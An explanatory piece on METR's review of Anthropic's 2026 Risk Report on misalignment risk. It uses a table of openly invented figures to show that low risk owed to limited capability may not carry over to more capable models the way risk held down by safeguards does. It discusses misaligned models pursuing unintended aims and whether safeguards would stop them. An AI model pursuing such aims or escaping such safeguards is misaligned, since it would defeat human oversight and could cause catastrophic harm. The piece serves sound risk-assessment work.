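Two systems can have the same low risk for different reasons, and one may become dangerous much sooner. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It makes separate claims about how likely different kinds of misalignment are, how much harm to expect and whether safeguards would stop it.

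The evaluation group METR reviewed these claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Their review was relatively brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

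The following invented figures show why the reason matters.

| | Limited capability | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a misaligned model is capable of causing a catastrophe | 0.1% | 50% |
| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 50% | 0.1% |
| Risk now | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Risk if the next model is certainly capable | 5% | 0.01% |

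The next model makes the first system 1,000 times as risky and the second only twice as risky. This assumes that the safeguards work equally well against a more capable model, which developers would have to test. If the risk is low because the model's capability is limited, the conclusion may not apply to the next model even if nothing else changes.

AI models may already be nearing capability levels that call for more caution. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
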